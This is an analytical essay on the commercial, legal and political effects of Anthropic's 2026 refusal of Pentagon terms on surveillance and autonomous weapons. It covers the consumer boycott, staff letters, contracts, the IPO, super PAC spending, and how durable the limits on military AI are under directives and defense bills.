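Claude reached first place in Apple's American App Store on Saturday 28 February, the day after Trump's order against Anthropic and OpenAI's announcement of its own Pentagon deal. Some social media users were urging people to drop OpenAI's ChatGPT, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). The market research firm Sensor Tower estimated in Lee (2026), *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, that Claude's American downloads rose by 37% on Friday and 51% on Saturday, which together doubled them. It also estimated that almost four times as many Americans deleted ChatGPT on Saturday as on Friday, and that Claude had more American downloads than ChatGPT for the first time on Monday.

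An Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) interpreted the downloads as a sign that consumers were siding with Anthropic. Advertising is another possible explanation, because Anthropic had run a Super Bowl campaign about OpenAI's decision to put ads in ChatGPT. 9to5Mac reported that Claude first entered the App Store's top ten on 13 February, two weeks before Trump's order. But Lee's figures show Claude climbing more than 20 places between 22 and 28 February. If both sources used the same chart, Claude had dropped out of the top 20 by 22 February, so the effect of the advertising had largely worn off and something else caused the second rise.

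Claude's rise in downloads may have come from publicity as much as approval. Few people outside the technology industry knew Claude, and the president had just attacked its maker. Knop's *After dispute with Pentagon* reports that Claude also topped Germany's App Store from the Monday. Anthropic's limit on surveillance protects only Americans, so the German downloads could reflect curiosity or dislike of Trump. But some of the movement was a protest against OpenAI, because publicity for Claude does not explain why people deleted ChatGPT or why ChatGPT's one-star reviews rose almost ninefold in a day.

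The protest was small next to ChatGPT's audience. Lee put ChatGPT's mobile audience at 60 times Claude's. ChatGPT's daily American users fell 13% on the Saturday but were only 2% below the previous week's level, so much of the drop was probably the usual weekend lull. Sensor Tower's public summary covers only the first days of the boycott, too short a period to show how many people stayed away.

Consumers are also not Anthropic's main source of income, since the company has concentrated on businesses and software developers. Its annualized revenue (a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve) rose from about $14 billion in February to $47 billion by the time it filed draft papers for a share offering, according to company figures reported by Particle News. A firm choosing an AI model to write code has little reason to care about the Pentagon's contract terms, and demand was so strong that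 Anthropic struggled to find enough computing power. The dispute therefore did not drive away business customers in large numbers, but we can't tell how many the refusal attracted, because we don't know how much Anthropic would have grown if it had accepted the Pentagon's terms.

### Staff

Employees have changed a company's decision before. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage for use in targeting. Several resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract. It then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

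Three surveys from the following years suggest how widely technical staff shared the protesters' view. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed AI professionals and later compared its results with a RAND Corporation survey of software engineers. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences.

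| Survey | Conducted | Answers | Response rate | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | 2019 | 164 | 1.4% | 38% positive about working on Pentagon projects, 40% neutral |
| Zhang and colleagues | September–October 2019 | 524 | 17% | 58% strongly opposed to researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, 6% to work on military logistics |
| RAND | 2021 | 1,178 | 1.1% | 71% uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised |

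Only about one in a hundred people answered the CSET and RAND surveys, so the answers may come mostly from people with strong feelings or spare time. Still, in all three surveys, technical staff distinguished between uses, and most did not reject military work as such. Zhang and colleagues found that 59% supported Google's withdrawal from Maven and 9% opposed it, and that 31% would resign or threaten to resign if their organisation worked on lethal autonomous weapons.

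In 2026 staff at Google and OpenAI protested again, and their demands were the ones the surveys would predict. Their open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asked both companies to keep refusing to allow domestic mass surveillance and killing without human oversight. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported that more than 200 employees had signed by 27 February. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* later reported over 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported nearly a thousand. Employees of the rival companies also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, left the company (Fortune, 2026).

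Neither company did what the letter asked. OpenAI announced its deal on the evening of 27 February. In late April Google agreed to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", although nearly 600 employees had signed a second letter opposing this. Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military.

Employees have lost bargaining power since 2018 for several reasons that current and former staff described in Nolan (2026), *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*. Layoffs have made people more cautious, and managers hope that AI will replace some engineers. After Maven, Google shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. In February 2025 it removed the pledge on weapons from its website, so protesters can no longer hold it to that promise. Engineers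 could refuse to join Maven because it was a separate project, but anyone who improves Gemini now improves the product that the Pentagon uses.

The 31% who said they would resign or threaten to resign were answering a hypothetical question about autonomous weapons. A contract for "any lawful purpose" permits such weapons without mentioning them. Few people are known to have left in 2026. Nobody appears to have repeated the survey since the big AI companies began signing these contracts, so it is unclear whether staff have changed their views or only their willingness to act on them.

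Protest affected the wording of OpenAI's contract. Sam Altman, its chief executive, apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee against some kinds of mass domestic surveillance. He found no such guarantee in Google's contract, which also obliges Google to adjust safety filters at the government's request. Far more of the early signatures came from Google staff, but it was OpenAI that customers boycotted. This suggests that customers had more influence than staff, although OpenAI is a much smaller company and two cases are too few to be sure.

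Anthropic's dispute with the government may have helped it recruit unhappy engineers from its rivals. Axios reported that the company got good publicity, particularly among technical talent. No published figures show how many people it hired because of the dispute, and its growth would have attracted engineers anyway.

### The lost contract and the companies that took it

The contract was small relative to Anthropic's revenue. OpenAI's replacement deal was worth up to $200 million (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store*), the same ceiling as Anthropic's 2025 agreement. Even if the Pentagon had paid Anthropic the full amount in one year, it would have been about 0.4% of the company's $47 billion in annualized revenue.

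Losing the Pentagon as a customer could cost more over time, because the next contracts may be much larger and the military will have built its systems around other models. By mid-June the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models. On 10 September Emil Michael said about 90% of the classified work had moved and that he expected to finish that month (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). Both figures come from the Pentagon and measure workload, not money.

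The dispute may not have been the only reason for the move. In June the department said it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider". Any military that depended on one supplier for its classified AI would have reason to add others, and better rival models would have taken some of the work anyway. But Trump had given agencies six months to stop using Anthropic, and the department could have diversified without dropping the company.

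OpenAI, Google, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted the Pentagon's terms, which weakened Anthropic's bargaining position because the Pentagon could buy from them instead. If they had refused too, the Pentagon would have had to accept some limits or try to compel the companies. The companies' employees wrote their letter to encourage a joint refusal, but each company had a reason to accept the terms, because the first to sign would get the work.

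Punishing Anthropic probably strengthened that incentive. Google could argue that refusing the clause carried serious legal and business risks, and this was easier to believe after the Pentagon blacklisted the only company that had refused. The designation raised every other company's estimate of $p$, which may have mattered more than the harm to Anthropic.

In 2018, rivals also bid for military work that Google's staff disliked. After Google left Maven, Microsoft and Amazon kept competing for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, according to Axios' *AI talent appears open to working on defense*. The Pentagon lost one supplier, but Google's withdrawal did not start a wider boycott.

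### The punishment

How much the designation hurt Anthropic depended on how widely it applied. The ban Hegseth announced on 27 February covered every military contractor and would have cut Anthropic off from many large companies, including the cloud providers that run its models. An Axios headline on 2 March read *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk*. The formal letter on 4 March was far narrower. In Amodei (2026), *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that the designation applied to customers only when they used Claude directly in Pentagon contracts, and that the vast majority were unaffected.

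The punishment looked ruinous on Friday but manageable by the following Thursday. Anthropic had to decide before it knew how severe the punishment would be. Hegseth had named his penalties and set a deadline, so by 26 February the chance of some punishment was high and the uncertainty was mostly about $C$.

In June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline. Hegseth posted that every passing day proved he had been right to throw the company out. The cloud analyst David Linthicum said the fight was hurting Anthropic's future valuation (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*).

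The June order may have had nothing to do with the refusal. According to media reports that Roytburg summarised, Amazon researchers had found that rephrasing a question made Fable reveal information about software vulnerabilities, and reported this to the White House. Anthropic called the flaw minor and said rival models could produce the same information. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the ability a normal feature of any model that can write secure code. The officials may have been alarmed, or they may have acted more readily because the company was already out of favour. Amazon's motives were also mixed, since it owns a large stake in Anthropic and sells competing models.

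The formula should count only costs that result from refusing. If the government would have issued the same order against any company with the same flaw, the order is a risk of building powerful models rather than a cost of refusing. Linthicum thought that OpenAI, too, might now hesitate before releasing its next model. There is no comparable case of how the Commerce Department treats a company that signed the Pentagon's clause, so it is unknown how much of the cost is due to the dispute.

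### Investors

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November, less than two months after the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of the company. The price of $83 per share was above the expected range and valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, beating the record of $75 billion that SpaceX had set in June (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

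Investors evidently did not think the exclusion would ruin the company, but that does not show that they rewarded the refusal. The rapid rise in revenue alone can explain the increase in valuation from about $965 billion in the spring. A contract worth at most $200 million is also too small to have a noticeable effect on a sale of $81.3 billion.

Other factors pushed the price down. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, listed investors' worries about the debt behind new data centres, a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia that led its chief executive to resign the week before, and the election of lawmakers who had campaigned against data centres. The shares opened above $111 and settled near $97, still about 17% above the offer price, but the company was worth less than the $2 trillion some had expected.

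Anthropic published its IPO filing weeks after Amodei had argued in an essay for slowing development of the most advanced models (PBS News' *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). In its prospectus, the company warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from AI. This candour might attract investors who value caution, but companies also have to disclose risks in a prospectus so that shareholders can't later sue over them.

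A better test is now possible. Anthropic's shares did not trade publicly during the dispute, so nobody could compare their price an hour before and after a court ruling. If the full D.C. Circuit agrees or refuses to rehear the case, the change in Anthropic's share price relative to other AI companies will give the first direct estimate of what investors think the exclusion costs.

### How polarization changes the sum

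So far $p$ has been a single number. If the parties take opposite sides on a company's limits, it depends on who governs. Let $q$ be the chance that a hostile administration is in office when a dispute arises, $h$ the chance that it punishes a refusal, and $f$ the chance that a friendly one does. Then

$$p = qh + (1-q)f$$

Suppose $h$ is 30%, $f$ is 4%, and each side is equally likely to win the election. Before the election, $p$ is 17%, below the invented example's 20% break-even point, so the company should insist on its limits. If the hostile side wins, $p$ rises to 30%, and the same refusal loses $200 million on average. If a contract lasts longer than a presidential term, a decision that looked sensible at signing can therefore look foolish two years later.

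A company that drops its limits also takes a political risk, because a later administration might exclude or investigate it for having helped the previous one spy on Americans. Polarization could make both keeping limits and dropping them dangerous, which gives companies a reason to say as little as possible about either.

Which administration is in power does not fully explain Anthropic's trouble, though, because Trump's Pentagon signed the July 2025 agreement with the two limits in place and only later asked the company to remove them.

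The gain from customers also depends on how strongly opponents of the refusal react. A reputation for safety might win $800 million of business from people who like the refusal and lose $200 million from people who don't, leaving the $600 million in the example. If the second group is angrier and withdraws $500 million, the net gain is $300 million and the break-even chance of punishment falls from 20% to 5%.

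Little of this had happened to Anthropic by May, when the polling firm Harris published its annual ranking of the reputations of America's 100 most visible companies. Axios, its partner, reported these results:

| Company | Overall rank, 2026 | Gap between Republicans' and Democrats' scores, 2026 | Gap, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 15th | 1 point | – |
| OpenAI | 68th | 12 points, higher among Republicans | 1 point, higher among Republicans |

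Two months earlier, only 14% of Republicans had sided with Anthropic over Hegseth. Many Republicans must have forgotten the dispute or had no strong objection to the company itself. A reputation score reflects more than a company's position in one dispute, and the people who know a company well enough to rate it may mostly be its users. Republicans who disliked the refusal but found Claude useful could have given Anthropic a good score.

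OpenAI's gap may have widened for reasons other than its Pentagon deal. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta, TikTok and X, and over the same two years Democrats became more suspicious of AI companies generally. John Gerzema, the head of Harris, said that all the AI firms except Anthropic had "shifted to the right". Without a survey from early 2026, it is impossible to tell how much of OpenAI's 12-point gap existed before the deal.

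Axios also noted that companies with narrow gaps between the parties tended to have better scores overall, partly because a company that one party dislikes has a lower average. Companies still have a commercial reason to avoid becoming a party symbol. Anthropic had so far avoided it, although the president had called it a "Radical Left" company.

### Drop the limits, keep them quietly or compete on them

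These incentives support three predictions about AI companies. They may drop their limits because Anthropic was punished for its own. They may keep their limits without advertising them, by putting safeguards in contracts and software that few outsiders see. Or they may compete on their limits, as carmakers do on crash-test results, because enough customers and engineers care about them.

Google's conduct fits the first prediction. It removed its public pledge in 2025 and signed the clause in 2026. Its contract says that Gemini "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human control, but experts told Nolan that the wording does not bind the Pentagon.

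OpenAI fits the predictions less clearly. It had said publicly that it supported Anthropic's two limits, took the contract that Anthropic lost, and then revised the wording under pressure. That could fit the second prediction if the revised terms hold. But outsiders cannot easily tell quiet limits from none, and OpenAI has published only part of the contract. Bullock warned that other clauses might undermine the assurances. In early November OpenAI also hired Dan Driscoll, who had resigned as Army secretary two months earlier. Fortune called the hire part of a "trend" towards defence work.

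Anthropic competes for customers by limiting how its AI can be used, but it insists on fewer limits than its reputation suggests. It had offered to give up most of its usage rules for the Pentagon. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of documents, obtained through a lawsuit, on the 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. All four companies agreed to build prototypes to improve "military advantage", for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting". Customers who moved to Claude because they wanted nothing to do with war may have misunderstood what Anthropic refused.

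The record for 2026 therefore supports the first prediction for most companies, which dropped their limits. One company competed on its limits, and another may have quietly kept some. Competing on limits can still make sense when most firms drop them, because a safety brand is worth more when only one company has it.

### Campaign money

AI companies and their leaders also tried to influence who makes the rules, mostly by funding super PACs, political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Two networks dominated this spending in the 2026 midterms, each with one arm supporting Democrats and another supporting Republicans.

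Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national standard that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave another $25 million (Sataua 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). Public First wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's associated nonprofit, the first $20 million of it in February, about two weeks before Trump's order against the company (Transformer, *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem*). Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending that money on elections, but Amodei personally gave $1 million that could be spent on them (Sledge 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*).

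The donations fit the theory that Anthropic competes on safety, but they also fit a less obvious form of self-interest. A law that imposed the same limits on every AI company would remove the disadvantage of being the only one to have them, since rivals couldn't take the lost contract and officials couldn't punish a company for obeying the law. It would also remove some of the advantage Anthropic gets from its reputation for safety. Amodei may also just believe the rules are needed. Both networks campaigned mainly on general AI regulation rather than military contracts, so the results are only indirect evidence of what voters think of refusals.

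The largest fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not get a friendlier candidate.

Among November's competitive races, the Leading the Future network spent the most on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Two super PACs linked to the network spent $4.8 million on her, and she lost by 51.1% to 46.7% to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The table counts the winners among the candidates named in Gage (2026), *The AI Factions*, a guide from a progressive institute. It leaves out the safe seats where Leading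 the Future also spent money.

| Network | Democrats who won | Republicans who won |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 1 of 1 | 0 of 3 |
| Public First | 4 of 4 | 1 of 5 |

All five Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost, regardless of which side of the AI debate supported them. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night. In Florida's 25th district, where the networks opposed each other directly, Jared Moskowitz, the Democrat Leading the Future supported, beat the Republican on whom Public First had spent $857,000. Gage warned that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave.

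Voters may have cared about AI without caring which network paid. In one poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, though more people named other factors, such as the cost of living and the Iran war (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #85*). Results were clearer on local ballots, where voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 measures. But those measures concerned electricity and land use, so they don't show whether voters think Claude should choose targets.

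The companies had noticed the public mood before the vote. Sledge calculated that the AI networks put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races, after spending $50.7 million in the primaries. In October Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working. The journalist Shakeel Hashim predicted in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI companies would soften their opposition to regulation, partly to prepare for a possible Democratic president after 2028. Leading the Future, which still had more than $20 million, said it would return for the 2028 election.

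## Whether rules on military AI last when power changes hands

The Pentagon turned against Anthropic's two limits within months of accepting them, with no election in between. Limits on military AI can take legal forms other than a contract, and who can remove a limit depends on its form.

| Form | Who can undo it | Shortest time needed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | The company | A day | Google dropped its public pledge on weapons in February 2025 |
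| Contract term | The customer, by leaving, or both sides together | Days to months | Anthropic's two limits for Pentagon work |
| Pentagon directive | The defense secretary or deputy secretary | Weeks to months | Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons |
| Executive order | The president | A day | Biden's 2023 order on AI |
| Federal statute | Both houses of Congress and the president, or two-thirds of each house without the president | Months, usually years | Reporting rules in the yearly defense acts |
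| Treaty | In American practice, the president alone | Usually six months to a year of notice | The treaty banning medium-range nuclear missiles, which Trump left in 2019 |

Treaties are less secure than they seem. The Senate must approve a treaty by a two-thirds vote, but presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking the Senate.

The third column gives the time a determined opponent would need to remove each rule. Many rules last far longer because nobody with the power to remove them wants to.

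### A directive that outlived three changes of president

Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023. Among other things, it required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, has no more legal protection than that order had, yet it has been in force since November 2012, including throughout Trump's first term. Biden's deputy defense secretary approved the current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which was still in force when Trump returned to office.

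One reason is that the directive forbids very little. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service reads this as requiring broad human involvement, not manual control, so a person could study the area, decide to launch the weapon and then let it operate by itself. On that reading, the directive would allow a weapon like Israel's Harpy, and a president who wants more autonomous weapons has little need to repeal it.

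The directive mostly slows the military down. Three senior officials must approve a covered weapon before formal development starts, and three must approve it again before troops use it. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold explain in *The NDAA* (2026) that the deputy secretary can waive these reviews for an "urgent military need".

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that requires Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year afterwards. According to the office of Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, the memorandum aims to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week later Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a hurried rewrite could endanger American troops and allies. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risk if it shortened testing or limited commanders' judgment.

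The deadline was 3 September. The Pentagon was still working on the update in late July and does not seem to have announced a new text since.

Outside experts disagree about how much needs changing. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends tighter definitions, because people use "autonomous weapons" to mean several different things. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, goes further and would count target-selection software as a weapon system in its own right. New definitions could matter more than a new principle, because most of the public wouldn't notice if the Pentagon kept the sentence about human judgment but narrowed the list of covered weapons.

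The yearly review gives this administration a regular chance to loosen the rule, and a later one could use the same reviews to tighten it.

### What a statute adds

Congress has never written the directive's requirements into law. It has used the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law that sets defense policy, to make the Pentagon report on them. Basumallik and colleagues, who work at the research group LawAI, trace three steps:

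- The act for 2024 requires a briefing to Congress's defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive.
- The act for 2025 requires yearly reports on the approval and use of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029.
- The act for 2026 requires written notice of each waiver within 30 days, with the reason, the weapon and the expected duration.

A defense secretary can still change or waive the directive, but the committees should find out, and the yearly reports will continue for almost a year after Trump's term ends. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon need not tell Congress when a waiver runs past its expected end, so an emergency exception could quietly become normal practice.

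A statute can also remain in force while little happens under it. The 2026 act required the Pentagon to set up a committee of senior officials by 1 April to plan for advanced AI, but it provided no staff or budget. By the end of June, no public document showed that the committee existed. The act also required the Pentagon to weigh the costs of slower AI development against the security risks. Hegseth gave his own answer in his January strategy memo, a few weeks after the act passed, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

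In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 against a moratorium on state AI laws. The vote only required senators to leave existing laws alone, though it is sometimes cited as proof that AI rules have bipartisan protection. In December 2025 negotiators left a similar proposal, which Trump supported, out of the 2026 defense act after what MeriTalk, a government technology news site, called "strong bipartisan resistance". Trump then signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He had wanted a statute because an executive order cannot repeal a state law.

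The difficulty of passing a federal law protects existing rules, including state laws. But state laws apply to companies and state agencies, and cannot control how the Pentagon uses its weapons. The current limits on military AI are in a directive that the administration can rewrite, so the difficulty of passing a law makes firmer limits harder to establish.

### The defense bills for 2027

Both houses have drafted such limits for the 2027 defense act. According to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026), the full House had passed its bill by mid-October, but in the Senate only the Armed Services Committee had approved a text. The two houses still had to agree on a single version.

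The House bill would make the Pentagon update its policy within a year and include procedures for identifying who authorizes, supervises and ends each use of force. According to the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, the new policy would also cover AI that recommends or influences decisions about force. That would include software that ranks targets for an officer.

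The Senate committee's more detailed text would put the directive's review process into law. It would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and shut it down, and that the weapon record how it selected targets. It would bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed, in a separate bill, barring AI from choosing targets for nuclear weapons, but the committee's text does not include that ban.

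Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the text largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority incorporated into its own draft. The text also includes much of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat from Arizona, and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Kelly wanted to keep humans in authority over lethal force. Republicans also got some of what they wanted, since the committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

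The Senate bill would require less human control than most Americans want. In February, 79% of Americans said that a human should always make the final decision on lethal force, the highest level of control. The bill would require the middle level, in which a person supervises the weapon and can stop it. A ship's Phalanx gun would probably meet this standard, but a Harpy that nobody can recall would be harder to approve.

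An administration that dislikes a rule can leave it in place and cut funding for the people who enforce it, so testing may be a weaker point than the rules' wording. The Senate committee would have the Pentagon's independent testing office check that these weapons work against an enemy who adapts, but the Pentagon has asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

Both bills address autonomous weapons, one of Anthropic's two limits. On the other, domestic surveillance, the Arms Control Association notes that the Senate text is vaguer than several rival Democratic proposals. Any law Congress passes would affect every supplier. OpenAI's and Google's contracts allow "any lawful use", so new legal limits would narrow them without either company having to refuse anything.

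### The thermostat model

Politicians deciding whether to pass such rules look at how many people want more regulation. The political scientist Christopher Wlezien proposed a way to interpret that number in 1995, in an article called *The Public as Thermostat*. People rarely know exactly how much policy there is, but they can tell whether they want more or less of it. In his model,

$$R = P^* - P$$

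where $R$ is the demand for more regulation, $P^*$ is the level people prefer and $P$ is the level they have now. A thermostat in a cold room calls for heat and stops when the room is warm, although its setting has not changed.

Wlezien tested the model on American opinion about government spending. Around 1980, about half of Americans said the country spent too little on defense. By 1985, after several years of Ronald Reagan's military build-up, fewer than one in five did. Most of those who changed their answer had probably gotten the increase they wanted, rather than turned against military force.

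The model predicts that deregulation raises demand for more rules and that new rules lower it, even if nobody's underlying preferences change. It also implies that when a large share of people say the government does "too little", many of them may want only modest regulation. Suppose three voters want regulation at levels 2, 4 and 8 on a scale of 10, and the current level is 1. All three say the government does too little. If Congress raises the level to 5, only the third still says so, and the other two now say it does too much.

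Polls on AI partly fit the model. In the Annenberg surveys, the share of Americans who said the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65% in early 2026 to 68% in the summer. Opinion in both parties moved the same way, as expected if everyone is reacting to the same lack of rules. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 71% of voters said they preferred candidates who support stricter guardrails on AI.

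The timing fits less well. The change in demand is

$$\Delta R = \Delta P^* - \Delta P$$

and federal rules did not loosen much between the two surveys. If anything $P$ rose slightly, because in June Trump asked companies to submit their models for voluntary review. The thermostat alone would therefore predict flat or falling demand. The 3-point rise is small enough to be chance. If it is real, it came from $P^*$, meaning that people had begun to want more regulation, perhaps because AI had become more capable. Both surveys also came after Trump revoked Biden's order, so they can't show whether the revocation itself raised demand.

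Responses to Pew's question about confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI fit the thermostatic model even worse. Under that model, both parties would have moved in the same direction, but Republicans and Democrats moved in opposite directions when the presidency changed hands.

The model also assumes that the public notices policy. Most people feel a tax rise, but few will hear about a revised Pentagon directive. If the Pentagon loosened Directive 3000.09, demand for stricter rules might not rise until something went wrong, but it could then rise quickly. If Congress instead passes a moderate law, the share saying "too little" will probably fall, and opponents will be able to present the drop as a backlash.

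### Whether a party label helps a rule

One view is that polarization destroys safety rules, because a rule that belongs to one party becomes a target when the other party wins, as Biden's order did. The opposite view is that a rule needs committed political backers, because politicians work hard for causes that win them votes or please their donors, and can indefinitely put off a cause that everybody mildly supports. Majorities in both parties have favored more AI regulation for years, but by the November election Congress had passed no general law on the safety of advanced AI.

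Both views can be right, because they concern different quantities. The expected benefit of a rule, counted in years, is roughly

$$V = a \times L$$

where $a$ is the chance that it passes and $L$ is how many years it then lasts. Take invented figures. If one party adopts the cause, the rule has a 50% chance of passing and lasts 4 years, which gives 2 expected years. If both parties mildly agree, it has a 10% chance and lasts 15 years, which gives 1.5. Partisanship wins narrowly. But if something raises the bipartisan rule's chance to 20%, its value doubles to 3 years and it wins comfortably.

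US climate policy has changed repeatedly with the party in power. Barack Obama joined the Paris Agreement by executive action, Trump left it, Biden rejoined, and Trump left again. Democrats had more success for a time with a statute, the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which gave large tax credits to clean energy and passed without any Republican votes. In July 2025, Republicans ended or shortened many of those credits in a budget law that no Democrat supported, but they largely kept support for nuclear power, geothermal energy and batteries.

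Laws passed by one party can last. Obama's health insurance law passed without Republican votes, but when Republicans controlled the White House and both houses of Congress in 2017, their attempt to repeal its main provisions failed in the Senate by one vote. Millions of people had insurance through the law and would have noticed losing it. Some clean energy credits similarly survived because Republican districts had factories that depended on them. A rule on human control of weapons has no such group of voters. The people it protects most directly are civilians near a foreign battlefield, and American arms makers might earn more without it. If only one party backed such a rule, it would probably fare more like the Paris Agreement than like the health insurance law.

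Arms control is one issue that stayed bipartisan. In 1991 Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican, started a program to secure and destroy the Soviet Union's nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. As Basumallik and colleagues recount, it began as a proposed amendment to the yearly defense bill, which Congress later used to expand it. The program has continued under presidents of both parties, as has the effective ban on government purchases from the Chinese telecommunications firms Huawei and ZTE, which Congress put into the defense act for 2019.

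These cases suggest how mild agreement can become law. Congress passes a defense act nearly every year, so an amendment to it can become law without having to pass as a separate bill. In terms of the formula, the defense act raises $a$ for rules that both parties can tolerate. This route suits limits on AI weapons, because Republicans and Democrats agree that a human should make the final decision on lethal force. It suits rules on domestic surveillance less well, and the Senate committee's vaguer language on that subject may be an early sign of this.

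The 36-point partisan gap on AI targeting in March shows how such rules could fail. Republicans might support a rule as a general principle but would not support the same text if they saw it as a judgment on Hegseth or a reward for Anthropic. Reed and Coons got their language into a Republican draft three months after the height of the dispute, which is better evidence of bipartisan agreement than polling.

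### A Democratic Congress and a Republican president

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Trump remains president until January 2029, so any bill needs his signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto. An override in the House takes 290 votes if every member votes. Democrats won 215 seats in 2024 and gained more than 40 in November. A gain of exactly 40 would give them 255, so they would need 35 Republican votes.

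Overriding a veto would take many Republican votes, but Congress has overridden Trump on the annual defense act before. He vetoed the 2021 act in December 2020, and the House voted 322 to 87 and the Senate 81 to 13 to override him. Most Republicans wanted that act for reasons other than AI, and a separate AI bill that only Democrats cared about would not have that support. If the 2027 act is unfinished when the new Congress meets, Democrats will have more influence over its wording, but they will also be tempted to add provisions that Republicans reject.

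After the election, the journalist Shakeel Hashim judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, but noted that Trump would still have to sign it. Under the thermostat model, Democrats have a reason not to hurry. If Trump vetoes a bill, $P$ stays low and demand for rules stays high until the 2028 election. If he signs a compromise, demand falls and Democrats lose part of their advantage.

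Congressional committees can hold hearings, issue subpoenas and refuse funding without the president's signature. From January, Democrats will lead the committees that receive the notices of waivers and changes to Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon's report on advanced AI is due on 31 January, in the new Congress's first month. Congress can use these powers to expose a loosened rule and make it politically damaging, but not to restore the old rule.

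### What officials think

Between elections, a rule depends on the officials who apply it, especially if it requires "appropriate" human judgment. Some of them are worried about AI. In *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (2 September 2026), DiMolfetta reported a survey in which dozens of current and former officials put the chance of humans losing control of AI at 10% or more. Nearly half of the respondents serve or have served in the Defense Department.

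*IST Convenes Industry, Government, and Researchers on AI and National Security Survey* (Verman and Karlen, 2026) describes what appears to be the same survey as the first of its kind among national security practitioners. Verman and Karlen's employer, the Institute for Security and Technology, ran it with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI. People worried about AI may have been more likely to answer a survey with that sponsor.

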